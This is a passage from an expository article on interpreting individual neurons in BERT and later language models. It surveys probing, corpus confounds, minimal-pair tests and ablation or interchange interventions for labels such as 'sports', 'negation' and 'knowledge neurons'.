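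Some of the overlap may have other causes. Spanish and French are closely related, and both often form the plural with "-s". Probeless also favours neurons with large activations, as neuron 1 in the example shows, and these could rank highly for any attribute in any language. But some pairs of rankings shared fewer neurons than expected by chance, so a fixed set of highly active neurons cannot fully explain the overlap. The result also depends on the method, since the Gaussian rankings rarely agreed across languages. The 70 shared neurons suggest that grammatical number is spread over a group rather than encoded in a single "plural" neuron.

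Another approach is to compare methods with each other, since no one knows which neurons are the correct answer for a concept. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) scored six methods by how well the neurons each one selected matched the others' selections. The paper first showed that a probe's accuracy reveals little about whether a method selected the right neurons. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a probe identified parts of speech with 81% accuracy from 30 randomly chosen BERT neurons and 92% from 100. With the same numbers of neurons selected by the best method, accuracy was 95% and 98%.

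They then compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from each pair of methods, measuring overlap as the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either list.

| Method | Average overlap with the others |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 |
| Linear probe, both penalties | 0.258 |
| Linear probe, λ₁ penalty only | 0.240 |
| Linear probe, λ₂ penalty only | 0.177 |
| Overlap of strong activations with the concept | 0.156 |
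| Gaussian probe | 0.086 |
| Random selection | 0.021 |

Every method agrees with the others far more than a random selection does, which is some evidence that they find the same real differences. But methods can agree and still be wrong, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can dominate the vote. Three of the six are the same linear probe with different penalties. Probeless is also less independent of them than it looks, because a strong λ₁ penalty first selects the neurons with the largest gaps between averages, which Probeless ranks highest. The Gaussian probe's low score may mean that it ranks neurons poorly, or that it detects patterns the others cannot, as with neuron 3 in the example.

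More recent work suggests that grammatical information is also concentrated in a small share of neurons in newer models. In *言語モデルの内部表現における文法情報の局所性について* (on the localisation of grammatical information), Sato, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) used Welch's t to choose 40 of the 4,096 hidden-state neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B. A probe using only those 40 neurons classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical with nearly 85% accuracy.

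### When topic and corpus go together

Grammatical labels have an advantage over "sports" because singular and plural nouns occur in every kind of text, while sport does not. If a researcher takes sports sentences mainly from Wikipedia and other sentences mainly from Quora, a probe can succeed by distinguishing Wikipedia text from Quora text, which is easy to do from BERT's activations.

Suppose a neuron has these average activations, which are invented:

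| | Sport | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Quora | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Sport raises the activation by only 0.1 in either corpus. Suppose that 90% of the sports sentences and 10% of the others come from Wikipedia. The neuron's average activation is then 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 on sports sentences and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 on the others. This gap of 0.74 would rank the neuron high for sport, although most of it comes from the difference between the corpora.

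A control task would not reveal the problem, because it tests for memorisation, whereas the probe has found real information in the activations about the wrong property. More sentences from the same sources would not help either. If all the sports sentences came from Wikipedia and all the others from Quora, no analysis of these data could separate the effect of topic from the effect of source.

The researcher needs sentences about sport and about other subjects from each corpus, and should compute the gap between the two groups within each corpus. A probe trained on Wikipedia should also work on Quora. Even then, sports sentences may differ from the others in more than their subject. Match reports contain many surnames, numbers and past-tense verbs, and a neuron that responds to surnames could pass the test in both corpora. To rule that out, the non-sports sentences need to contain surnames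 too.

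## Tests with minimally altered sentences

No one can match two collections of text on every trait that tends to accompany sport. Minimal pairs avoid most of this matching, and the quantity of interest is

d = a(s₁) − a(s₀),

where a(s₁) is the neuron's activation on the sentence with the concept and a(s₀) its activation on the sentence without it. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Because the two differ so little, a difference in the model's preference should come from the broken rule rather than from surface form.

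Hardly any edit changes only one thing. Replacing "match" with "battle" removes sport but also adds violence. A tester therefore needs several kinds of edit, chosen so that the likely rival explanations predict different results.

### Edits for a "sports" neuron

A neuron labelled "sports" on the basis of Wikipedia sentences might actually respond to sports vocabulary or to encyclopedic style. Four invented sentences are enough to distinguish these possibilities.

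| Sentence | About sport | Sports words | Encyclopaedic style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller (born 1971) is a Swiss tennis player who won two national titles. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keller (born 1971) is a Swiss pianist who won two national prizes. | No | No | Yes |
| He sent it curling past the man in gloves, and half the city sang. | Yes | No | No |
| The minister dropped the ball, then tried to move the goalposts. | No | Yes | No |

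Under all three explanations, the neuron should activate strongly on the first sentence, which is typical of the ten Wikipedia sentences that activate such a neuron most. The predictions differ for the other sentences. A neuron that encodes the topic should also activate strongly on the sentence about the man in gloves, one that encodes vocabulary on the sentence about the minister, and one that encodes style on the sentence about the pianist.

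The result for the sentence without sports vocabulary is the hardest to interpret. If the neuron's activation stays low, either the label is wrong or BERT has not inferred that the sentence describes a football match. The tester can check for this inference by adding "They were playing" and a masked word. If BERT gives "football" a high probability there but not after a similar sentence about a concert, it has inferred the subject, and the low activation is evidence against the label.

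BERT can identify a sport from a single word. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested it on 34 two-sentence passages with the last word missing. In one, a man scores a touchdown, and the missing word is the game he enjoys. The expected word was among BERT-base's top five predictions for 52.9% of the passages. After Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, it was still among them for 36.1%. Many of the passages BERT still completed correctly contained a telltale word, such as "touchdown" for football or "checkmate" for chess. A neuron labelled "sports" could likewise be responding to single words, and testing it only on match reports would not reveal this.

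### Edits for a "negation" neuron

The main alternative explanation for a "negation" neuron is that it responds to the word "not" itself. The following sentences, also invented, distinguish a response to that word from a response to negative words in general, and both from a response to how negation changes a sentence's meaning.

| Sentence | Did the guard lock the gate? | Contains "not" | Contains a negative word |
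|---|---|---|---|
| The guard did indeed lock the gate. | Yes | No | No |
| The guard did not lock the gate. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The guard never locked the gate. | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody locked the gate. | No | No | Yes |
| The guard failed to lock the gate. | No | No | No |
| It is not true that the guard did not lock the gate. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The guard not only locked the gate but chained it. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

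The first two sentences are a minimal pair, but they cannot distinguish the three possibilities. The sentences with "never" and "nobody" test whether the neuron responds to more than one word. Those with "failed to", the double negation and "not only" test whether it responds to the meaning. The tester should decide whether "failed to" counts as negation before looking at the activations, because this is partly a matter of definition.

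"Indeed" again controls for the extra word. BERT adds a position vector to each token, so inserting a word changes the vectors of all the words after it. Replacing "not" with "indeed" keeps the sentence length and word order the same. Suppose the activation is 0.2 on "The guard did lock the gate", 1.0 with "not" added and 0.9 with "indeed" added. Adding "not" raises the activation by 0.8, but 0.7 of that rise comes from adding any adverb. The tester should also measure the activation at a word that both sentences contain, such as "gate", or at the CLS token, because a difference at the position of "not" might reflect only the identity of the word.

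A high success rate on ordinary text is no substitute for varying the cue. Suppose, to take another invented case, that a neuron's activation exceeds some threshold on 90% of sentences negated with "not" and on 10% of those negated in other ways. If a share q of the negated sentences use "not", the neuron detects

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

of them. In a corpus where q is 95%, that is 86%, and "negation" looks like a good label. In a set with equal numbers of both kinds, it is 50%. The neuron has not changed, and it was tracking the word all along. Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, report that "not", including its contraction, makes up 57% of negation cues and "no" another 21%. With that mixture the neuron would detect 56%. A separate rate for each cue avoids the problem, since it does not depend on how common the cues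 are.

"Not" has a consistent trend along 77 of BERT's final CLS neurons, so neurons that pass only the first comparison should be easy to find.

### What BERT predicts after "not"

A neuron that encodes the meaning of negated sentences is plausible only if BERT represents that meaning somewhere. Ettinger tested this by examining the words BERT predicts, using 72 sentences built from 18 nouns and taken from an experiment on human readers. The sentences had the form "A robin is a …" and "A robin is not a …", with "bird" and "tree" as the two possible endings. Both BERT-base and BERT-large gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negated ones. For the robin sentences, BERT-large's top two predictions were "bird" then "robin" without the negation, and "robin" then "bird" with it.

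This failure is striking, but people have little reason to write sentences like "A robin is not a tree", so a network that learns to predict real text gains little by expecting them. In the original experiment, an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after the last word also did not adjust to the negation, although people do not make this mistake when they have time to think.

Ettinger got quite different results with more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very …", where the choices are "difficult" and "easy". BERT-base favoured the true ending in 87.5% of the negated sentences and BERT-large in 100%. In the smoking example, BERT-large ranked "difficult" above "easy" in the affirmative sentence and below it in the negated one. However, the whole supplementary set has only 16 items, and both models again scored 0% on the negated sentences in its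 less natural half. Ettinger suspects that BERT succeeded where it had often seen similar statements in training. If so, it has learned which words usually follow "isn't very" in such contexts, which is different from reversing the truth of a sentence.

### An apparent success that fails the controls

A fairer test should not depend on facts about robins. In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) wrote passages that contain all the necessary information, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to …". They kept only passages where the model's top prediction repeated the verb, here "smoke". About 2.4 million passages met this condition for BERT-base, and the researchers randomly selected up to 20 verbs for each combination of name and profession, which left about 364,000 passages. They then made one change at a time and counted how often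 the model stopped repeating the verb.

| Change | Does the verb still fit? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negate the second sentence | No | 3.6% | 44.7% | 64.7% |
| Negate the first sentence | No | 1.2% | 16.5% | 82.8% |
| Negate both sentences | Yes | 1.5% | 9.7% | 43.5% |
| Add "very" before "happy" | Yes | 25.5% | 42.9% | 26.0% |

A model that handled negation correctly would have high figures in the first two rows and low figures in the others. BERT-base changes its prediction about seven times as often for "very" as for a negation in the same sentence, so insensitivity to small edits evidently doesn't explain its failure.

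The word "very" affects BERT-large almost as much as negation does, although it doesn't change whether Jessica is happy to smoke. Every model starts from 100% repetition by construction, so any disturbance can only lower the rate. The 44.7% for negation therefore shows little about sensitivity to negation unless it is compared with the figure for a harmless word.

A second control changes whether the sentences are about one person or two. If Joyce likes to smoke and Janet does not, there is no contradiction, so negating the sentence about Janet should matter much less than negating a second sentence about Joyce. But BERT-large stopped repeating the verb in 47.9% of passages about two people of the same gender, compared with 41.1% of passages about one person. RoBERTa-large did better. When the first sentence was negative, it stopped repeating the verb in 64.1% of passages about one person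 but in only 1.9% of those about two people of the same gender.

Kletz and colleagues conclude that only RoBERTa-large shows a reasonable grasp of verbal negation. But its 43.5% for double negation is hard to reconcile with full understanding, because the verb fits there. The contradictions are also slightly loose, since someone who likes to smoke may still be unhappy about it on a particular day. That might justify some repetition after a negated second sentence, but not BERT-base's insensitivity to negation in both positions.

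### Traces of "not" in nearby words

Other experiments easily find negation in BERT's vectors. In *Tracking the Traces of Passivization and Negation in Contextualized Representations* (2020), Celikkanat, Virpioja and colleagues used pairs such as "The boy is playing the piano" and "The boy is not playing the piano". They took the vector of a word that both sentences share and trained a classifier to identify which sentence it came from. No word appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising particular verbs or nouns.

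| Word, in BERT-base's final layer | Accuracy on 1,000 template pairs | Accuracy on 400 pairs from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 100% | 92% |
| Subject | 92% | 80% |
| Object | 90% | 89% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The vector for "piano" therefore usually reveals whether the boy is playing it.

The traces are less general than these accuracies suggest. When Celikkanat and colleagues removed the directions that revealed negation in the template sentences, accuracy on those sentences fell to about 50%. On the second dataset, a newly trained classifier still did fairly well after the same removal, with the partial exception of subjects in the last layers. Removing the directions found on verbs also left traces on subjects. BERT may mark negation differently in different kinds of sentence and on different kinds of word, or it may mark it redundantly, so that some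 directions remain when others are removed. Either possibility makes it less likely that a single negation neuron behaves the same way at every token.

In their probing study, Kletz and colleagues used ordinary text instead of matched pairs. They took 80,000 sentences, half of which contained exactly one "not", and chose a random token from each. They excluded "not" itself and any auxiliary verb that could contract with it. A small classifier predicted from the token's vector in cased BERT-base whether the sentence contained "not", with 74.3% accuracy. Accuracy averaged 3.0 percentage points higher for tokens within the scope of "not", the part of the sentence it negates, than for tokens outside the scope at the same distance from "not".

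This result could suggest that BERT represents what is being negated. The researchers then repeated the procedure on RoBERTa-large with words that negate nothing.

| Word to detect | Accuracy | Advantage of tokens in the same clause or scope |
|---|---|---|
| not | 76.6% | 2.6 points |
| house | 79.1% | 4.7 points |
| often | 77.1% | 5.5 points |
| big | 75.2% | 1.1 points |
| wrote | 81.2% | 3.3 points |

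"House" is at least as easy to detect as "not", and its traces stay within the clause even more consistently. The scope of a negation is often just its clause, so the apparent sensitivity to scope may be a general tendency for words to leave traces on their neighbours. The comparison is inexact because Kletz and colleagues defined scope a little more narrowly than clause, and they ran these controls only on RoBERTa-large. Still, detecting "not" in a vector does not by itself show that the vector encodes negation.

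BERT-base seems to encode something about the grammatical consequences of negation, beyond the presence of the word "not". English allows "Sam didn't find any books" but not "Sam found any books", so "not" affects whether "any" or "some" can follow. Kletz and colleagues hid such words and trained a classifier to predict, from the vector of another token, whether the missing word was of the "any" or "some" type. With BERT-base, the classifier was 7.4 points more accurate for tokens within the scope of "not" than for tokens outside it at the same distance. This gap is more than twice as large as the one for detecting "not". However, the classifier may partly have recognised other features of sentences that contain "any".

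### A cue without a reversal

The two sets of results are compatible because detecting "not" and reversing the truth of a sentence are different computations. As a toy model, let t be 1 if the subject is a robin and −1 if it is an oak, and let n be 1 if the sentence contains "not" and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network's vectors hold both numbers, and the network predicts "bird" rather than "tree" when a score is positive.

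| Sentence | t | n | Score 6t − n | Score 6t(1 − 2n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a … | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A robin is not a … | 1 | 1 | 5 | −6 |
| An oak is a … | −1 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| An oak is not a … | −1 | 1 | −7 | 6 |

With the first score, the network gets every affirmative sentence right and every negated one wrong, as BERT did in Ettinger's simple test. Yet a probe could read n from the vector without error, and n has a small effect on the output. Giving n more weight does not solve the problem. With 6t − 12n, the network would correctly reject "bird" in the negated robin sentence, but it would also reject "bird" more strongly in the negated oak sentence, where "bird" is correct. The second score gets all four sentences right because it multiplies t by a term that depends on n, so "not" shifts the prediction in opposite directions for robins and oaks.

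A neuron that detected the word "not" would perfectly distinguish sentences with "not" from matched sentences with "indeed". If it also responded to "never" and "nobody", "negation words" would be a fair label for it. The broader label "negation" would require evidence from sentences that contain a negation word but have no negative meaning, or the reverse. BERT-base's predictions give little reason to expect a neuron that tracks negative meaning in such sentences.

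### Labels with exceptions built in

A single word may be too crude a label for a neuron. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) describe each neuron with a logical formula made of simple concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. They score each formula with the overlap measure from *Network Dissection*, but for text they count inputs instead of image area. The search starts with single concepts, then repeatedly adds one concept to each of the ten best formulas and keeps the ten best results.

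Suppose a neuron is active on 100 sentences. "Not" occurs in 60 sentences, including 50 of those 100, so the label "not" scores 50/110, or 0.45. If "never" occurs in 30 sentences without "not", and 25 of them activate the neuron, the formula "not OR never" scores 75/115, or 0.65. If ten of the sentences with "not" contain "not only" and none of these activates the neuron, excluding them raises the score to 75/105, or 0.71. The final formula describes what the neuron responds to and shows where the label "not" fails.

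In an image network, the best single-concept label for one unit was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts scored 0.17. It included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and several other venues, but excluded football fields. "Sports field" would be a much better label than "bullring", but it would wrongly include football fields.

The language model that Mu and Andreas examined was a BiLSTM, not BERT. A BiLSTM is an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. This one had learned to judge whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. They studied the 1,024 neurons in the layer just before the output, using 10,000 sentence pairs. The available concepts were parts of speech, the 2,000 most common words and the degree of overlap between the two sentences.

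Neuron 39 is the closest that network has to a negation neuron. Its formula, which scores 0.465, requires "nobody" in the hypothesis and excludes a few unrelated features of the premise, such as the word "hair". The neuron's output weights favour "contradiction" and count against "follows". Based on this, Mu and Andreas took a premise saying that three women are preparing a meal and changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The original hypothesis follows from the premise. The altered one neither follows from it nor contradicts it, because someone else might be cooking too, but the model switched its answer from "follows" to "contradiction".

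Like "not only" in the sentences about the guard, "nobody but" contains a negative word without denying the main statement, yet the model reacted as if it did. The label therefore made it possible to predict a mistake, which lists of top-activating sentences rarely do. But adding "nobody" changes the activations of many neurons at once, so the test does not show that neuron 39 caused the switch, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof. They also built the examples by hand.

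Another neuron's formula is "inside OR not OR indoors OR moving OR something", all in the hypothesis, and it scores only 0.151. A tester who tried just "not" and "indeed" on this neuron might well find a difference and call it a negation neuron, without trying "indoors". Longer formulas guard against that mistake, but with thousands of concepts to choose from, the search can improve its score by adding conditions that happen to fit these 10,000 pairs. The exclusion of "hair" looks like one of them. Scores for the language model were still rising at formulas of more than 30 concepts.

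The BiLSTM tended to be less accurate when a neuron with a well-fitting formula was active, with a correlation of −0.60 between score and accuracy. In the image network, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the available concepts. Judging inferences takes more than spotting words, so a neuron that a short formula about words describes well probably implements a shortcut.

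### Minimal pairs in newer models

No one appears to have published a minimal-pair test of a single BERT neuron labelled "sports" or "negation". The closest recent work, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025), applies such pairs to grammar in larger decoders. It covers 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For seven models, the researchers recorded the hidden state of every layer at the last token. They then selected the 1% of coordinates (768 of 76,800 in GPT-2 XL) whose activations differed most in size between the two versions, as measured by Welch's t.

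The selection is stable. When the researchers split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and selected coordinates from each half, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their members. To test whether coordinates with unusually large or variable activations could produce this agreement, they randomly labelled half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to about 1%, the level expected by chance.

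However, a stable coordinate is not necessarily specific to one phenomenon. One coordinate in Gemma was in the top 1% for 52 of the 67 phenomena. A researcher who tested only one of those 52 could have named the coordinate after it, and the coordinate would have passed a repeat of the test on new pairs. The only way to avoid this mistake is to test pairs for other concepts as well.

A further control replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no rule. The coordinates that responded most to these replacements overlapped by 13.3% with those for agreement, the matching of forms such as "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark". Different categories of agreement overlapped with each other by 15.3% to 23.2%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement coordinates mainly capture syntax. However, the 13.3%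 overlap is only slightly below the lowest overlap between agreement categories, and it is larger than the 5.7% to 8.2% that agreement shares with other kinds of grammatical error. Some of the coordinates may respond to an unexpected word, whether or not it is ungrammatical.

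## Tests that alter the neuron itself

Rewriting a sentence changes many activations at once. To find out whether BERT relies on a particular neuron, a researcher has to keep the sentence the same, change that neuron's value while the network runs, and check whether the output changes.

### Three ways to change an activation

Let a(x) be a neuron's activation on input x, and let f(x; c) be the network's output on x when the researcher holds the neuron at c. The output could be the probability that a particular word fills a gap in x. Without an intervention, the output is f(x; a(x)).

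Ablation sets the neuron to zero. Its effect is

f(x; a(x)) − f(x; 0).

If setting a neuron to zero has a large effect, the output depends on the neuron's usual value, but the effect doesn't show what that value encodes. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6 and is slightly higher for sentences about sport. Zero is far outside this range, so ablation may disrupt BERT's predictions on match reports and recipes alike. Setting the neuron to its average of 5 removes the information about sport with less disruption. BERT predicts masked words far worse without its two outlier neurons, but this doesn't show that they encode the topic of the test sentences.

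Scaling multiplies the activation by a number λ, which gives the output

f(x; λa(x)).

Multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor λ ablates the neuron when λ = 0 and doubles its activation when λ = 2. If "goal" becomes steadily more likely in a match report as λ rises from 0 to 2, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. But scaling has little effect when the activation is close to zero, so it cannot show whether activating a "sports" neuron that is inactive on a recipe would make BERT treat the recipe as a match report.

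An interchange intervention uses two inputs. The researcher runs input A, records the neuron's activation, and runs input B with that value in place of its own:

f(B; a(A)).

Suppose BERT completes sentence A, "The lamp is on, so the room is …", with "bright" and sentence B, "The lamp is not on, so the room is …", with "dark". If the neuron encodes the negation, replacing its activation on B with its activation on A should move the prediction for B towards "bright", and the reverse replacement should move the prediction for A towards "dark". Exchanging activations between two negated sentences should change little. If it changes a lot, the neuron also encodes something else. An advantage over ablation is that the network really produces the inserted value, although that value may never occur alongside B's other activations.

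### Why one neuron may show no effect

A network may use a neuron even when an intervention on that neuron changes nothing, because other neurons may carry the same information. Suppose two neurons are both 1 when a sentence is negated and 0 otherwise, and a later step treats the sentence as negated if their sum is above 0.5. If one neuron is set to 0 for a negated sentence, the sum is still 1, so the later step still treats the sentence as negated.

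| Neurons set to zero | Sum for a negated sentence | Treated as negated? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Yes |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 0 | No |

If two neurons are redundant, ablating them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though the network depends entirely on the pair. A null result therefore shows only that the network does not need that neuron on the inputs tested. Ablating pairs would solve the problem in this case, but a layer with 768 neurons has 294,528 pairs, and the redundancy may involve far more than two neurons.

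Antverg and Belinkov set growing groups of hidden-state neurons to zero in multilingual BERT. In most of their tests, they could remove about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without causing more errors in the predicted words. Starting with the neurons ranked highest for a grammatical attribute made no clear difference compared with starting with the lowest. The model made many errors only after they had removed 600 to 700 neurons, and it then mostly predicted meaningless punctuation.

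The experiment may exaggerate how many neurons BERT can do without. The researchers did not mask any words, so the model only had to reproduce a word that was already in its input. Predicting a hidden word from its context is harder and might depend on more neurons.

### Neurons that predict and neurons that matter

Because ablation revealed so little, Antverg and Belinkov tried pushing the activations from one grammatical value towards another. For a word with value z, such as present tense, and a target value z′, such as past tense, they changed each selected neuron j by the rule

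hⱼ ← hⱼ + αⱼ (qⱼ(z′) − qⱼ(z)),

where qⱼ is the neuron's average activation on words with the given value. The coefficient αⱼ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked. If the intervention works as intended, "makes" becomes "made". A change to "prepared" does not count, because it replaces the verb, and neither does "make", because it is not in the past tense.

Pushing 50 neurons in layer 2 towards the other Spanish gender produced the intended change in 37% of predictions and errors of any kind in 49%. Setting 50 neurons from the same ranking to zero produced no intended changes and caused errors in 1%.

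The researchers then compared the three rankings they had earlier judged by probe accuracy. For layer 12, the table gives the share of predictions that had changed as intended when altering more neurons stopped helping, and the number of neurons altered by then.

| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60 neurons) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
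| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking is last in every row, although it had selected the best small groups of neurons when the measure was a probe's accuracy. Probeless had usually done worse than the other two on that measure, but here it did best in most cases and needed fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov call this the second pitfall of analysing neurons with probes, because the neurons that best predict an attribute are not necessarily those the model uses for it. Some neurons both predict an attribute and are used for it, since all three rankings produced far more intended changes than random or reversed rankings.

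However, the design of the comparison favours Probeless, because the rule moves each neuron in proportion to the gap between its two averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same gap. With a coefficient of 8, a neuron with a gap of 2 moves by 16, while one with a gap of 0.5 moves by only 4, even if the second separates the two values more cleanly. Probeless may therefore score better partly because its neurons move further. Ablation does not have this bias, and it showed no clear difference between the rankings. The case for distinguishing encoded from used information is still sound, but this experiment is weaker evidence that Probeless finds the neurons the model uses.

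A coefficient of 8 also pushes the top-ranked neurons far beyond their usual values. The result shows that a researcher can steer the model through these neurons, but not that the model relies on their ordinary variation. The steering is imprecise too. Probeless caused more unintended errors than the other rankings, so the neurons it selects probably serve other purposes as well.

The results for ordinary English BERT are similar, but the gap between the two rankings is smaller. For tense, Probeless produced the intended change in 47% to 55% of predictions with 20 or 30 neurons. The linear ranking reached 49% to 59% but needed 40 to 70 neurons. These tests altered groups of neurons, so they don't support a label for any single neuron.

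### The sentiment neuron

The best precedent for a single concept neuron predates BERT. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units separated positive from negative film reviews almost as accurately as all the units together. When the researchers held that unit at a high or a low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews. Labelled data and an intervention therefore both supported the label "sentiment", and no one has reported both kinds of evidence for a "sports" or "negation" neuron in BERT.

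In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) re-examined the sentiment unit. Removing it from a sentiment classifier's input barely affected accuracy, and 100 randomly chosen units did better than the sentiment unit alone. Much of the information about sentiment was evidently available elsewhere in the network.

These results are compatible, because holding a unit at an extreme value can steer the text even if many other units carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from a classifier, not from the network while it generated text, so they did not test whether the network needs the unit to produce a positive review. The label "sentiment" may well be accurate, but calling the unit *the* sentiment neuron wrongly suggests that no other unit carries this information.

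### Knowledge neurons in BERT

The best-known interventions on BERT's feed-forward neurons concern facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues searched for neurons that BERT uses to complete statements such as "The capital of Ireland is …". They gave each neuron the score

ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα,

where ā is the neuron's activation, P(c) is the probability of the correct word with the neuron held at c, and P′ is the derivative of P. They kept the neurons that scored highly on several phrasings of the same fact, usually only a handful.

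Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct word by about 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31%. Altering neurons chosen instead for their high activations had almost no effect. This is evidence against assuming that the neurons that respond most strongly to a sentence determine the output.

The ablation result is not very surprising, because the researchers had selected neurons for the property they then measured. The integral they used equals P(ā) − P(0), which is the effect of ablating that one neuron. Consistent scores across different phrasings are better evidence, as is the effect of doubling, which the selection did not guarantee. Dai and colleagues also found that the neurons were more active on web sentences that express the fact than on sentences that only mention its subject.

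Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) replied in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* by applying the same method to grammatical phenomena, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. They found neurons for such agreement, which people would not usually call a stored fact, just as readily. They also found that altering the neurons often shifts the probabilities without changing which word the model prefers. For instance, a 29% fall takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which may still be the highest in the vocabulary. They conclude that feed-forward weights store complex patterns that influence particular words, but that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

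According to the critique, the neurons affect the output but are misnamed. This problem applies to concept labels generally. Altering a neuron can show that it affects whether the model outputs "Dublin", but not whether it represents Ireland's capital, Irish place names or a common sequence of words. Testing the neuron on other questions with the answer "Dublin", and on paraphrases worded quite differently, would help distinguish these possibilities.

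Dai and colleagues' findings are compatible with the interpretability illusion. Their findings concern neurons' effects on predictions, while the illusion concerns a different kind of neuron and labels taken from top-activating sentences. A neuron could raise the probability of "Dublin" in a sentence about Ireland and still have top sentences about football in one corpus and cookery in another. A label based on either set of sentences would be wrong, even though the neuron does affect the prediction.

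### Interchange interventions for negation in BERT

The 2020 study of lexical entailment mentioned earlier used interchange interventions on a BERT trained to draw inferences under negation. Its design shows how to test a specific hypothesis about a representation. Let r be 1 if the word in the first sentence is more specific than the one in the second, as with "poodle" and "dog", and −1 if it is more general. Let n be 1 if the sentences are negated and 0 otherwise. The second sentence follows from the first when

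r(1 − 2n) = 1.

For example, "She does not own a car" implies "She does not own a taxi", because r = −1 and n = 1. Suppose a researcher takes the vector that supposedly stores r from the run on "He owns a poodle" and "He owns a dog", where r = 1, and inserts it into the run on the car pair. If the vector does store r, then r becomes 1 while n stays the same, so BERT should now answer that the inference does not follow. If it stores the final answer instead, BERT should still answer that the inference follows, because the poodle inference is valid.

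BERT's answers matched such predictions on subsets of the examples but not on all of them, which is why the paper's title includes the words "partially embed". The result is some of the best evidence that a trained BERT can combine negation with the meanings of words, rather than just detect "not". But each exchange replaced a whole vector of 768 neurons, and any one of them could be irrelevant, so the study doesn't justify labelling any single neuron "negation".

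### How a decoder finds an athlete's sport

No comparable test exists for sport as a topic in BERT, but in *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how a decoder, Pythia 2.8B, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They gave it the names of about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They found that feed-forward steps in the early layers combine the parts of a name and add information about the sport to the hidden state at the name's last token. A linear probe can read the sport there, and later attention steps carry it to the position where the model predicts the answer.

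The researchers had hoped to explain how each neuron contributed to the lookup, but did not succeed. The lookup seemed to be spread over many neurons in several layers, with no intermediate steps that a person could interpret. The label "plays basketball" could therefore fit a direction in the hidden state even though it fits no single neuron. Recalling an athlete's sport is also a different task from recognising that a text is about sport. A neuron that helps identify athletes by name would activate on many match reports, so a reader might call it "sports". But it could be inactive on a report about an unnamed school team.

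### Restoring neurons under negation

Interventions on negation have become much more detailed in newer models, though mostly in decoders. In October 2026, Yoon, Lim and colleagues compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. Among questions they had first answered correctly, eight models repeated their original answer to between 37% and 71% of the negated versions. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so models newer than BERT also have difficulty with negation.

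To find the neurons involved, the researchers examined cases in which Gemma 3 12B did change its answer to a suitable alternative. Let g be the log-probability of the alternative minus that of the original answer. Each feed-forward neuron's score is

S = (m_neg − m_orig) × ∂g/∂m,

where m_neg and m_orig are its activations with and without the negation. If an activation rises from 1 to 3 and the gradient is 0.2, the score is 0.4. This estimates how much g would fall if the neuron returned to its original value. Among 353,280 neurons in the later layers, the top 1% accounted for 39.7% of the total positive score, and the top 10% for 75.5%.

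The score is only an estimate, so Yoon and colleagues tested the top 256 neurons directly on 1,540 question pairs that they had not used for selection. They ran the negated question with each of these neurons restored to its value from the original question, and measured the shift

(g_neg − g_int) / (g_neg − g_orig),

where g_int is the value after the intervention. If g is −5 for the original question, 3 for the negated one and 1 after the intervention, the shift is 2/8, or 25%. They did the same for five attention heads. The random controls had the same number of components in each layer.

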